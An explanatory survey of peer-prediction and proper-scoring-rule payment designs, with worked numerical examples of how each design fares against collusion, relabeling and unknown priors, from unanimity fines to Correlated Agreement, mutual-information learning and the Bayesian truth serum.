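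The break-even probability alone determines which equilibria exist. If the payments must lie between 0 and 1, the only other thing that matters is the ratio of the two lines' slopes, which determines how the equilibria compare in pay. The buyer can choose both the break-even probability and the ratio, because any two lines that cross between 0.62 and 0.78 come from some strictly proper rule, provided the line for "good" has the greater slope.

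The next table compares the quadratic rule, rescaled so that its payments run from 0 to 1, with the payments that maximize the difference between what truthful reporting pays and what the best-paid other informative equilibrium pays. An equilibrium is informative unless agents always give the same answer.

| What all raters do | Quadratic rule | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always "good" | 1.000 | 0.415 |
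| Always "bad" | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| Report honestly | 0.753 | 0.341 |
| Report "good" honestly, but sometimes say "good" after seeing "bad" | 0.797 | 0.333 |
| Report "bad" honestly, but sometimes say "bad" after seeing "good" | 0.684 | 0.333 |
| Say "good" after seeing "bad", and sometimes after seeing "good" | 0.716 | 0.300 |
| Say "good" about 70% of the time, whatever they saw | 0.700 | 0.293 |

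Under the quadratic rule, raters earn more if they all report "good" for about a fifth of their "bad" signals than if they all report honestly. The rule pays at least 0.82 whenever the peer says "good" and at most 0.42 whenever the peer says "bad", so all raters earn more when they all say "good" more often.

The widest-gap payments are 1 if both raters say "bad", nothing if they disagree, and 0.415 if both say "good". The last figure comes from the formula

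√[P(bad | bad) P(bad | good) / (P(good | bad) P(good | good))]

where P(good | bad) is the probability that the peer sees "good" when the rater saw "bad", and so on. At the optimum, the two closest rivals earn the same. Changing the ratio of the slopes increases honesty's lead over one of them and reduces its lead over the other, so the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal. For some priors the best scheme has a different form, and for others no scheme attains the widest gap, although the buyer can get as close to it as she likes.

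With payments scaled from 0 to 1, truthful reporting here pays at most 0.008 more than the next informative equilibrium. In Kong and colleagues' example, where the share of customers a restaurant satisfies is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, the difference is at most about 0.0012. Making truthful reporting pay ten cents more per review would then require a top payment of more than $80.

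### Fining unanimous raters

Under the widest-gap payments, raters still earn the most by always saying "bad". To fix this, Kong and colleagues fine a rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect the fine, so the equilibria stay the same. Raters who all give the same answer every time are always fined, while honest raters are fined only when all the others see the same signal.

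In a small group, honest raters often all give the same report and are fined for it. Kong and colleagues point out that with two raters no scheme can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In the 90% example, their proof needs 21 raters and a fine of about 0.68. Raters who always say "bad" then earn 0.32, and honest ones earn 0.333. Fining unanimous "bad" reports more than unanimous "good" ones would reduce the number of raters to 14, because honest raters rarely all see "bad". Kong and colleagues calculate that no more than 30 raters are needed for an item whose share of "good" signals is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%.

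The comparison ignores the effort raters save by not looking. If looking takes effort, the fine must also offset that saving, which requires larger payments or more raters.

### Making unanimity unstable

Jurca and Faltings had earlier tried to remove the unwanted equilibria altogether by adding constraints to the linear program that finds the cheapest payments. The constraints require a report of "bad" to pay slightly more than "good" when all the other raters say "good", and the reverse when they all say "bad". A rater who expects all the others to agree then gains by giving the opposite report.

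These constraints explain why the scheme needs four raters. Honesty is an equilibrium only if "bad" pays more than "good" for some number of "good" reports among the other raters, and "good" pays more for some higher number. Under the new constraints, neither number can be zero or the total number of other raters, so there must be at least three other raters.

They illustrate the scheme with the plumber example, except that a bad plumber now satisfies 15% of customers instead of 20%. Honest reporting must pay at least 1 more than lying, and each report is compared with three others. The lowest average payments for an honest report are listed below, where "swapping" means that everyone reports the opposite of what they saw.

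| Requirement on unanimous reports | If swapping may be an equilibrium | If it may not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| They must earn less than honest reports | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| They must not be an equilibrium | 1.37 | 1.82 |

Full protection therefore costs 58% more than none. Jurca and Faltings also propose the cheaper requirement in the middle row, which allows the unanimous equilibria to remain but ensures that they pay less than honest reporting. In this example, it costs only 13% more than no protection, even with swapping ruled out. But unanimous reporters earn almost as much as honest ones, so a buyer would again have to add the cost of effort.

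The most expensive scheme pays 6.29 for a "satisfied" report and 12.36 for a "dissatisfied" one when exactly two of the other three customers report the same. It also pays a tiny amount for contradicting a unanimous group. If three customers always report "dissatisfied" and the fourth always reports "satisfied", the three earn 12.36 each and the fourth earns the tiny amount. None of them would earn more by switching alone. Customers who took turns in the fourth role would average 9.27 each, five times what they would earn by reporting honestly.

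Jurca and Faltings's constraints cover only groups in which everyone follows the same rule without randomizing, and the two treat other kinds of collusion separately. They argue that a public blog post could organize a group where everyone does the same thing, but that the organizer of a scheme with different roles would have to contact each member individually. Kong and colleagues' payments have no equilibria in which participants play different roles.

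### The relabeling that no payment can beat

All these schemes require the buyer to know the prior. Kong and Schoenebeck show that without this knowledge the buyer cannot guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium. Their argument has four premises:

1. Payments depend only on what the raters report. Raters may report anything, including predictions about each other, but the buyer neither checks the truth nor uses the prior.
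2. The raters share a prior and can adapt their strategies to it.
3. The scheme has to work for a whole class of priors, and if a prior is in the class, so is the same prior with its signals relabeled.
4. Relabeling the signals changes what an honest rater reports.

Suppose 90% of the items are good and the raters are honest. They report "good" 74% of the time. Now suppose only 10% are good and the raters have agreed to report the opposite of what they see. They see "bad" 74% of the time, so they again report "good" 74% of the time, and every pattern of reports is as likely as before. A buyer who sees only the reports cannot tell the two situations apart and must pay the same in both. Each rater also faces the same choice in both, so if honesty is an equilibrium in one, reporting the opposite is an equilibrium in the other.

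Let H(90) be the average pay of honest raters when 90% of the items are good and S(90) the average pay of raters who swap, and define H(10) and S(10) in the same way. Then S(90) = H(10) and S(10) = H(90). If honesty always paid strictly more than swapping, we would have

H(90) > S(90) = H(10) > S(10) = H(90)

which is impossible. With more than two signals, the raters can apply the same relabeling repeatedly until the signals return to their original names, and the chain of inequalities closes in the same way.

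The theorem rules out only a scheme that makes honesty pay more than swapping for every prior, so a scheme may still do this for some priors. If the buyer knows that good items are more common, the third premise fails and the argument no longer applies. Kong and colleagues can therefore make honesty the best-paid equilibrium when the signals are not equally common. For some priors, their payments leave swapping as an equilibrium but make it pay less than honesty. For others, including the 90% example, swapping is no longer an equilibrium. Before any fines, raters who all swapped in that example would earn 0.62, nearly twice what honest raters earn, but any one of them would earn more by always saying "bad".

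Relabeling also demands more of the raters than always saying "good", because they must look at what they are rating and all relabel their signals in the same way. Kong and Schoenebeck consider this unnatural and risky, so they aim for a scheme in which honesty pays as much as relabeling and more than any other equilibrium. Their Disagreement Mechanism asks each rater for her signal and for a prediction of the others' reports. It pays for the prediction with a proper scoring rule and fines a rater whose prediction differs from that of a peer who reported the same signal. These payments make honesty a strict equilibrium, and the buyer does not need to know the prior. But raters who all say "good" and predict that everyone will say "good" are also paid well.

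To fix this, Kong and Schoenebeck split the raters into two groups and charge each group what the other earns, so these payments add up to zero. They then add a bonus based on two other raters chosen at random. If those two raters' reports differ, the bonus is the Hellinger divergence between their predictions, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If the reports match but the predictions don't, the bonus is negative. In the setting of the two-rater example, but with a larger group, honest raters predict 0.68 or 0.32, which gives a divergence of 0.134. Two raters disagree 32% of the time, so the average bonus is 0.043. Raters who all say "good" get no bonus, and raters who swap get 0.043.

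Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty and its relabelings pay more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. Raters can earn more than this by using different strategies. For example, three raters get a bonus of 1 each if each always reports a different one of three signals and predicts the other two with equal probability. The theorem limits such gains to 4√2 m/√n for m signals and n raters. With two signals, it takes about 12,800 raters to bring the limit down to 0.1, which is still more than twice the honest bonus in the example. The true gains may be much smaller than the limit.

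### Do raters choose the best-paid equilibrium?

If raters can talk beforehand, they have a reason to settle on the equilibrium that pays everyone most. Truthful reporting is also easy to describe, and the buyer can recommend it. Without that conversation, each rater has to guess what the others will do, and an equilibrium that pays everyone well can still be a bad choice for a rater who doubts that the others will follow it.

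The widest-gap payments have this weakness. In the 90% example, a rater who sees "good" should report it only if she expects her peer to say "good" with probability above 0.707. If everyone else is honest, that probability is 0.784. Once 10% of the raters always say "bad", it falls below 0.707, and she should say "bad" whatever she saw. The fine for unanimity lowers everyone's pay in the bad equilibrium, but it gives no rater an incentive to report differently, because it is the same whichever report she makes. Jurca and Faltings's constraints do give each rater that incentive, though it is tiny.

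If raters don't choose by comparing equilibria, the gap in pay between equilibria doesn't affect their behaviour, and honesty is just one strict equilibrium among several. In an experiment that Kong and colleagues cite, Gao and colleagues found that online workers reported honestly more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments, although nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium. A buyer who expects raters to adjust to one another by trial and error might instead maximize, for example, the share of careless raters at which honesty is still optimal for the others. In the 90% example, raising the payment for two "good" reports from 0.415 to 0.49 keeps honesty optimal even if up to 14% of raters always give the same answer, whichever answer it is.

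Comparing only equilibria also overlooks collusion among only some of the raters. Suppose that 20 of the 21 raters in the 90% example agree always to say "bad" and the last one is honest. The honest rater says "good" 74% of the time, and the others then escape the fine. They earn 0.79 each on average, more than twice what they would earn if everyone were honest. This isn't an equilibrium, because the honest rater loses money and would do better to join them. If she did, all 21 would pay the fine, so the 20 do best if she stays honest.

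## Payments built from known or estimated correlations

A buyer who has reports on only one item cannot tell whether two raters agree because both looked carefully or because both habitually say "good". If the same raters report on several items, their other reports show how often they would match by chance, and the buyer can subtract that from their pay.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) applies this idea to yes-or-no questions. The buyer picks one item that both raters have reported on, then a second item for each rater, with the two second items different from each other. A rater earns 1 if the two reports on the shared item match, and loses 1 if her report on her second item matches the peer's report on the peer's second item. Reports on different items match only by chance, so the average deduction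 equals the rate of chance agreement.

In the two-rater example, honest raters match 68% of the time on the shared item and 50% of the time across different items, so each earns 0.18 on average, more than the 0.1 cost of looking. Raters who always say "good" earn 0 because they match every time in both comparisons. Raters who toss coins also earn 0, however biased the coins, because they match equally often in both.

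The deduction also means the buyer doesn't need to know the prior. A rater's expected pay for saying "good" is the probability she assigns to her peer saying "good" about the shared item, minus how often the peer says "good" in general, so she breaks even when the two are equal. Seeing "good" raises her probability above the peer's general frequency, and seeing "bad" lowers it below.

The break-even therefore rises with the share of good items in the batch, from 0.5 when half are good to 0.74 when 90% are. The one-item payment designed for a half-good batch had a fixed break-even, and raters who knew that 90% of the items were good said "good" whatever they saw.

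To show that honesty is also the highest-paying equilibrium, Dasgupta and Ghosh write every way of reporting as a mixture of four strategies: reporting honestly, reporting the opposite, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad". The last two add nothing to the expected payment. If a rater gives weight a to honesty and b to the opposite, and her peer gives weights a′ and b′, each has an expected payment of 0.18 (a − b)(a′ − b′). This is largest when both are fully honest or both always report the opposite. Kong and Schoenebeck's relabeling argument shows that no payment rule can separate those two cases without some knowledge of the prior.

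The buyer still needs a rough idea of the prior to set the size of the payment. If a share P of the items is good and the raters are right with probabilities p and q, honesty earns

2P(1 − P)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Two raters who are each right 80% of the time are more likely to agree when they rate the same item than when they rate different items. The difference in probability is 0.18 if half the items are good, 0.065 if 90% are, and 0.007 if 99% are. In the last case, covering an effort cost of 0.1 takes a payment of about 14 for each agreement on the same item, with an equal deduction for each agreement on different items. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore assume a known bound on how unequal the shares of good and bad items can be.

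Payments are negative when the raters disagree on the shared item and match on the others, so a buyer who cannot charge raters has to add a constant. In the even batch, scaling the payments by 0.556 makes it just worthwhile for raters to look, at an expected cost of 0.1. Adding a constant that keeps every payment at or above zero raises the expected cost to 0.656. The cheapest one-item payment cost 0.378, but the buyer had to know the prior to use it.

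Everyone guessing remains an equilibrium, because a rater whose peer guesses earns 0 even if she looks. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters who always look can remove this equilibrium, even if the buyer does not know who they are, provided the payments are large enough. If the peer is a trusted rater 5% of the time and everyone else guesses, a payment of 1 per agreement gives a rater only 0.009 more for looking, so the payment must be about 11 to cover her effort. Once everyone looks, the buyer then pays 2 per report on average, twenty times the effort cost.

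### Grades that go together

The natural extension to several grades again pays 1 for a match and deducts 1 for a chance match. It often fails, and the correlation matrix shows why. For signals i and j,

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that the rater sees i and the peer sees j on the same item. In the two-rater example, both see "good" with probability 0.34, against 0.25 by chance, so that entry is 0.09. The entry for two "bad" signals is also 0.09, and the two for different signals are −0.09. Every row and column adds up to zero.

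Let S be a table that assigns a score to each pair of reports. The buyer pays the score for the shared item and deducts the score for the two different items. If the raters turn signals i and j into reports F(i) and G(j), the expected payment is the sum over all pairs of

Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j))

A rater who always gives the same report has an expected payment of zero for any table S, because each row and column of Δ sums to zero.

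Suppose two students grade essays as poor, fair or good. Half the essays are weak and receive these grades with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The rest are strong, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The correlation matrix is:

| | Peer sees "poor" | Peer sees "fair" | Peer sees "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sees "poor" | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Rater sees "fair" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Rater sees "good" | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

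The adjacent grades "poor" and "fair" are positively correlated, because both suggest a weak essay. If the school pays only for exact matches, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.14. Graders who say "poor" whenever they see "poor" or "fair" also earn the two off-diagonal entries of 0.02 for that pair, bringing their total to 0.18. Honesty is not an equilibrium either, because a grader who saw "fair" gains more by saying "poor". Her signal raises the chance that her peer says "poor" by 0.067 and the chance that her peer says "fair" by only 0.033.

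Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) prove in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that paying for exact matches is strongly truthful if each signal an agent receives makes every other signal less likely for their peer. The condition is also necessary when Δ is symmetric. It is plausible for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks.

For other questions, the Correlated Agreement mechanism scores a pair of reports as 1 if the corresponding entry of Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the essay example, "poor" and "fair" now count as a match, and honest graders earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.18.

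No strategy pays more than honest reporting. With a table of zeros and ones, the expected payment under any strategies is the sum of some of the entries of Δ. Under honest reporting, the sum includes every positive entry and no negative one, so no other selection can have a larger sum. Effortless reports earn zero in expectation. The mechanism is therefore informed truthful whatever the correlations are, and the buyer needs to know only the signs of the entries of Δ.

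| What both graders do | Exact matches | Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Say "poor" after seeing "poor" or "fair" | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always say "poor" | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Correlated Agreement does not guarantee strong truthfulness. Graders who never report "fair" earn as much as honest ones, although they are not simply relabeling the grades. The "poor" and "fair" rows of Δ have the same signs, so Correlated Agreement treats the two grades as one. Shnayder and colleagues argue that a grader who has already made the effort has no reason to lie. That holds if one reading settles the grade, but if telling "poor" from "fair" takes a second reading, the payment gives her no reason to do it.

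With more grades, the signs can differ from row to row. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, no two rows have the same signs, and Shnayder and colleagues find that Correlated Agreement is strongly truthful.

Shnayder and colleagues also checked real grades, using 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. The condition for paying for exact matches held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with four or five. Correlated Agreement could distinguish all the grades in roughly half the questions. They estimated the correlation matrices from the grades students reported, assuming these were close to what the students really thought.

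Even when Δ is known exactly, there may be no table S that makes the payment strongly truthful. Suppose "poor" and "fair" are interchangeable, so that each has correlation x with itself and a smaller positive correlation y with the other. Let A be the total score for the two matching pairs of these grades, and B the total for the two mixed pairs. Honesty must pay more than when only one grader swaps the two labels, which requires A > B. It must also pay more than when both graders merge the two grades, whether they report both as "poor" or both as "fair". Honesty must therefore beat the average of those two payments, which requires B > A. Both conditions cannot hold, so no such S exists in this case.

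### Estimating the signs from the reports

A school that doesn't know the signs of Δ can estimate them from the grades it collects. But if it uses the same grades to choose the table and to compute payments from it, each report affects both, and the proof for Correlated Agreement no longer applies because it assumes a fixed table.

Suppose two raters answer 25 yes-or-no items by tossing fair coins. Their reports will show some accidental correlation, and the estimated table will reward it whether it is positive or negative. The raters earn about 0.08 per item on average, nearly half of what honest raters earn in the two-rater example. The table fits the noise in their reports, just as a flexible statistical model can fit noise in the data used to build it.

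Shnayder and colleagues remove this gain by splitting the items at random into two halves and using the reports on each half to determine the table for the other. Coin tosses in one half are unrelated to the table from the other, so they earn nothing on average. Raters can still distort the table, but they gain little by doing so. The highest average payment under any table of zeros and ones is the sum of the positive entries of Δ, which honest raters already earn if the estimated signs are right. Other strategies can therefore gain at most what honest raters lose through estimation errors.

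The number of items needed to keep that loss below ε with probability 1 − δ grows as n³ log(1/δ)/ε², where n is the number of signals. For three grades and a loss of 0.02, n³/ε² is 67,500, before multiplying by log(1/δ) and any constant.

That figure covers the worst case, and the essay example is much easier. If both graders have marked the same 100 essays, a simple estimate gets the sign of the largest entry, 0.09, right almost every time. It gets the sign of the smallest entry, 0.01, wrong about a third of the time with 100 essays and about 7% of the time with 1,000. But a wrong sign on that entry lowers honest graders' expected payment by only 0.01.

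### Raters of different kinds

Few students mark 100 essays, so a school would have to pool the grades of many students. Pooling requires them to grade similarly enough that the signs of Δ are the same for every pair of students. They need not be equally accurate, because Correlated Agreement uses only those signs.

A harsh grader can violate this condition. Suppose she grades a weak essay as poor, fair or good with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a strong one with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. For her, "fair" suggests a strong essay. If the school pairs her with one of the earlier graders and uses the earlier graders' signs, she expects to lose 0.1 by honestly reporting "fair" and to gain 0.1 by reporting "good".

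The school could estimate a separate matrix for every pair of graders, but 100 graders form 4,950 pairs, most of which share few essays or none. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2017) extends Correlated Agreement to such cases. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) describes the extension as covering raters who each belong, at least approximately, to one of a fixed number of types. With three types, the school needs only six matrices, one for each combination of types. A grader who fits none of the types is still scored with the wrong signs, as the harsh grader was.

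### Learning the scoring table

Schoenebeck and Yu also replace the table of zeros and ones with one that distinguishes "poor" from "fair". For each pair of reports, let R be the probability of seeing that pair on the same item, divided by the probability of getting it by chance. In the essay example, R is 1.44 for two "poor" grades, 1.22 for "poor" and "fair", and 0.5 for "poor" and "good". One version of their mechanism pays

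1 + ln R(reports on the shared item) − R(reports on two different items)

If both raters are honest, R averages 1 over different items, so an honest rater's expected payment is the average of ln R on the shared item. This average is the Shannon mutual information between the two signals, which measures how much you can learn about one rater's signal from the other's. It is 0.079 in the essay example.

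The buyer doesn't know R, but any other table K can take its place. The payment then becomes K for the shared item minus e^(K−1) for the different items, and honest raters expect the sum over all pairs of

P(i, j) K(i, j) − P(i) P(j) e^(K(i, j) − 1)

Each term is largest when K = 1 + ln R, and the sum then equals the mutual information. Every other table gives a smaller sum, so the expected payment is a lower bound on the mutual information. Schoenebeck and Yu therefore treat payment design as a learning problem. They set aside some items and use the reports on them to find the table that maximizes the bound.

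The same bound protects the buyer from misreporting. If raters change their reports by a fixed rule, their true signals are in effect scored with a rearranged table, and no table pays more than the mutual information. Randomizing reports can't raise the payment either, so raters can't earn more than the mutual information by sabotaging the items used for learning. Honest raters earn the mutual information minus the learning error, and if that error is small enough, only strategies that relabel the signals can earn as much.

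In the essay example, honest graders earn 0.079 on average, while graders who merge "fair" into "poor" earn 0.071, even if the school learns its table from their merged grades. The mechanism therefore rewards the distinction that Correlated Agreement ignores, but only by 0.008, while single payments range from about −1.3 to 0.95. The learning error must stay below 0.008. For a learning error of ε, some of Schoenebeck and Yu's bounds on the number of learning items grow as 1/ε², which is about 15,000 here before constants. Many fewer items would probably be enough in this example, because small errors near the best table reduce the average payment only slightly.

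The buyer can learn the table by counting how often each pair of grades occurs and computing R from the counts. The number of items this requires grows at least with the number of possible pairs. The buyer can instead choose the best table directly from a limited family, which can work even when the reports are continuous. In Schoenebeck and Yu's example, drivers report their commute times on the same route. If the times are normally distributed, the best table is a quadratic function of the two reported times, so the buyer needs to learn only a few coefficients.

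Correlated Agreement is a special case of this method that measures dependence by total variation, half the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Δ. This quantity is 0.18 in the essay example. For commute times, Correlated Agreement pays a driver according to whether the pair of reports falls inside an ellipse. A driver with an extremely long commute may know that her report will fall outside the ellipse whatever the other driver reports, so she can report a shorter commute without lowering her payment.

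With many raters, the buyer has to choose which ones to compare. If only one of a rater's 50 possible peers does any work, random pairing divides her expected pay by 50. Schoenebeck and Yu propose training a classifier to predict her report from everyone else's. R is the probability the classifier gave her actual report, divided by how often she gives that report. If the classifier predicted "good" with probability 0.6 and she says "good" 40% of the time, R is 1.5. Adding raters who report noise then doesn't reduce her pay, as long as the classifier learns to ignore them.

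All these guarantees are approximate, and Schoenebeck and Yu prove that their approach cannot make them exact. For any fixed number of items, the expected value of an estimate is a polynomial in the probabilities of the signals. Mutual information is not a polynomial, so no estimate equals it on average for every distribution. Kong's 2020 determinant-based payments avoid this problem by using a different measure of dependence.

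### What several tasks cannot do

Learning the table from the reports also makes the payments independent of what the labels mean. If one rater in the two-rater example always reports the opposite of what she saw, the estimated table rewards disagreement, and she still earns 0.18. Honesty is no longer a strict equilibrium, because a single rater can relabel her signals without earning less.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) show in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that every payment rule has this problem. Their argument is the same as Kong and Schoenebeck's for raters who all relabel together, except that one rater relabels while the others are honest. If the buyer thinks two situations are possible, and they differ only in that this rater's signals have swapped names, no payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium in both.

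For yes-or-no questions, the buyer can rule out swapped labels by assuming that raters are right more than half the time, since swapping one rater's labels would then make her signals negatively correlated with everyone else's. Dasgupta and Ghosh make this assumption.

Zheng and colleagues also give an exact condition for honesty to be a strict equilibrium when payments score each of a rater's reports separately, as nearly all known mechanisms do. The expected payment for each report is linear in the rater's belief about the others' reports, so the payment divides the possible beliefs into regions with one best report in each, just as a break-even probability does for yes-or-no reports. The condition is that every belief a signal could produce lies inside the region for that signal. With several items, the buyer can make the regions depend on the others' overall report frequencies, so the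 condition has to hold only for each set of frequencies separately. This dependence is limited because the frequencies can affect the payment only through the reports on the other items.

Their last result limits what a buyer can ask for. Suppose two raters form independent impressions of an essay whose true mark is 0, 1 or 2, and the buyer, unsure how accurate they are, wants each rater to report only the mark she expects. A scoring rule can elicit this number if the true mark eventually becomes known. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the true mark stays unknown, no payment that scores each report separately can elicit it. Among reports that are linear in the rater's probabilities, such a payment can elicit only those that reveal all the probabilities. The buyer therefore has to ask for the probability of each mark and calculate the expected mark from them.

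### When raters treat tasks differently

Most of these results assume that a rater uses the same strategy for every item. The buyer can make this assumption less restrictive by shuffling each rater's list separately. Suppose two raters agree to say "good" about the first half of their lists and "bad" about the second half. If both lists are in the same order, the raters always match on a shared item and match half the time across different items, so each earns 0.5 without looking at the items, compared with 0.18 for honesty. If the buyer shuffles the lists separately, the raters match half the time in both cases and earn 0.

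Shnayder and colleagues prove that when the lists are shuffled separately, a rater who varies her strategy by position in any way earns the same on average as one who applies the average of those strategies to every item. According to Zheng and colleagues, the assumption also doesn't affect whether there is a payment that scores each report separately and makes honesty a strict equilibrium.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honesty is an equilibrium even when raters can choose a different strategy for each item, provided that each report counts equally often towards the reward and the deduction. If a report counted only towards the reward, a rater would earn most from it by giving the more common answer, as when raters are paid simply for agreeing. Raters must also expect their peers to be equally good on every item, or they would save their effort for the items with better peers.

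Shuffling doesn't help when raters can see differences between the items. Suppose half the essays come from an advanced class, where 90% are good, and half from a beginners' class, where 10% are. Two raters who say "good" to every advanced essay and "bad" to every beginner's essay earn 0.5 each without reading anything. Honesty is also no longer an equilibrium. A rater who sees a bad essay from the advanced class expects her peer to call it good with probability 0.62, while the peer says "good" only half the time overall, so she expects to earn more by saying "good".

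The school can fix this by choosing the essays for the deduction from the same class as the shared essay. Honest raters then earn 0.065 per essay, and raters who make no effort earn 0. But the school has to know which differences the raters can see, and raters could use any feature they both notice with little effort, such as an essay's length, in the same way as the class.

Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem. If raters are right 80% of the time on easy items but only 60% on hard ones, honest reports in a batch split evenly between two answers earn an average of 0.18 on the easy items and 0.02 on the hard ones. Payments scaled to just cover an effort cost of 0.1 on the easy items give raters no reason to look at the hard ones, which would need a scale nine times as large. Dasgupta and Ghosh leave the design of payments for visibly harder tasks as an open problem.

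## Prior-optimized and detail-free designs

All the payments so far rely on some knowledge of the distribution of beliefs or signals. A prior-optimized payment is computed for a single known distribution. A detail-free payment (the scoring-rule literature says "prior-independent") works without knowledge of that distribution. Most designs fall between the two. The linear program for peer prediction requires every probability, the V-shaped rule requires only the prior, and Correlated Agreement requires only the signs of the correlations. Zheng and colleagues describe a designer's knowledge as a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one, so a larger set means that one payment has to handle more cases.

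### What a fixed scoring rule can guarantee

A buyer may have to choose a scoring rule before learning the prior. Li and colleagues compare such fixed rules on questions that have the same best possible gain, c. The quadratic rule does worst when the prior is 0.5 and the signal moves the belief up or down by c, which gives it a gain of c². The running example is such a case with c = 0.3, so the V-shaped rule has a gain of 0.3 and the quadratic rule 0.09.

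The quadratic rule never does worse. Merging all posteriors above the prior into their average, and all those below it into theirs, leaves the V-shaped rule's gain unchanged, because its arms are straight, and can only lower the quadratic rule's gain. After merging, the signal moves the belief either up by u or down by d. If A is the average upward move, the variance is A(u + d), and u + d is at least 4A, so the quadratic rule's gain is at least 4A². The best gain, c, is A divided by the larger of m and 1 − m, where m is the prior, so c is at most 2A. The quadratic rule's gain is therefore at least c².

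Other fixed rules face the same difficulty. The payment limits cap the total curvature of G at 2. The V-shaped rule puts all of it at the prior, but a buyer who doesn't know the prior has to spread it out. If a signal moves the belief by 0.05 either way, no fixed G can have an average gain above 0.0028 over all priors from 0.05 to 0.95. The quadratic rule has a gain of 0.0025 at each of these priors, while a V with its tip at the prior has a gain between 0.026 and 0.05.

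Li and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is within a factor of 32 of the best fixed rule. For weak signals the factor is much smaller, because repeating the averaging argument with c held constant gives a limit of about 2c². These bounds apply only to fixed rules, and the quadratic rule can lose a factor of 1/c compared with the V-shaped rule.

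### Preparing for the worst case

A buyer who can list the possible situations can do better than a fixed rule. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, look for the rule that maximizes the smallest effort gain over such a list. They limit an honest rater's average payment, rather than each payment, to between 0 and 1, so G must also lie between 0 and 1. With a single known situation, the best curve is again a V. In the running example its gain is 0.6, but a rater who bets on the wrong side must pay the buyer 1.

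When the list is finite, a linear program finds the best rule. Suppose the buyer must use one rule for a rater who will face either the running example or the peer-grading question. In the peer-grading question, reading moves the rater's belief from 0.8 to either 0.9 or 0.4.

| Curve | Gain on the running example | Gain on the peer-grading question |
|---|---|---|
| V with its tip at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
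| V with its tip at 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Linear program | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The program's curve bends at both priors. It falls from 1 to 0 at a belief of 0.5, rises slowly to 0.13 at 0.8, then rises steeply back to 1.

When the list of possible signals is endless and the signals get ever weaker, the familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules become optimal. As with the coin, the gain from a small move in belief is half the curvature of G times the variance of the move. If a signal of a given variance can arrive at any prior, the worst prior is where G curves least, so the best smooth G has constant curvature and is therefore quadratic. For coin flips, the variance at belief q is proportional to q(1 − q), so the best smooth G keeps q(1 − q)G″(q) constant and is therefore logarithmic.

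Both theorems hold only in the limit and only among smooth rules. The logarithmic result also depends on capping average payments instead of individual ones. Chen and Yu show that no list makes the quadratic rule the only best choice before the limit. The theorems therefore support using these rules when raters gather many small pieces of evidence, but not when each rater reads an essay once.

### How much it helps to know the prior

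As with several criteria, an error of e in the prior reduces the V-shaped rule's effort gain by at most 3e. In the peer-grading example, where 80% of submissions pass and the best gain is 0.10, this bound guarantees no gain once the error exceeds about 0.03. The actual loss depends on the direction of the error. If the school estimates the pass rate at 0.75, the gain is still 0.093. At 0.85 it is 0.047, and at 0.90 it is zero, because neither posterior is above the tip of the V. If the estimate exceeds about 0.86, the school would do better with the quadratic rule, which needs no estimate and has a gain of 0.04.

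Li and colleagues also bound the number of past samples the school needs. With n criteria, (1/e²) ln(n/e) samples keep the average loss below 4e. For five criteria and an e of 0.05, about 1,840 samples keep it below 0.2. Few courses have that many graded submissions. A loss of 0.2 is also twice the whole gain in the peer-grading example, and no rule with payments between 0 and 1 can have a gain above 0.5. Lowering the limit on the loss to 0.05 would take about 38,000 samples.

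The bound does not give a useful guarantee for a single course, but the typical error is small. With 400 graded submissions, a pass rate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.02, and an error of that size leaves a gain of between 0.078 and 0.097.

A buyer without past data could try different rules and watch how raters respond. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) studies this problem for a buyer who meets raters repeatedly. It measures regret, the total profit lost compared with using the best rule from the start, and constructs a case in which the loss per round cannot shrink to zero. The rater in this case has three possible actions, and she takes the one the buyer wants only at one exact value of a payment. A lower value leads her to one of the other actions, and a higher value to the third. The buyer can narrow down the right value by repeated halving without ever hitting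 it, so the loss in the thousandth round is about as large as in the first.

The running example does not have this problem. The V-shaped rule still just covers the effort cost of 0.1 when scaled down to a third of its size, and any larger payment also works. A buyer who halves the search range at each step soon overpays by only a little. Learning is difficult when a rater can choose among several effort levels and the buyer wants one in the middle.

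### Asking raters for the missing prior

In peer prediction, the raters usually know things about the distribution that the buyer doesn't. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks them for it. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A high score goes to answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted. For an answer that a share x of raters give, the score is

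ln(x / y)

where y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions with the logarithmic rule, using the actual shares as the truth.

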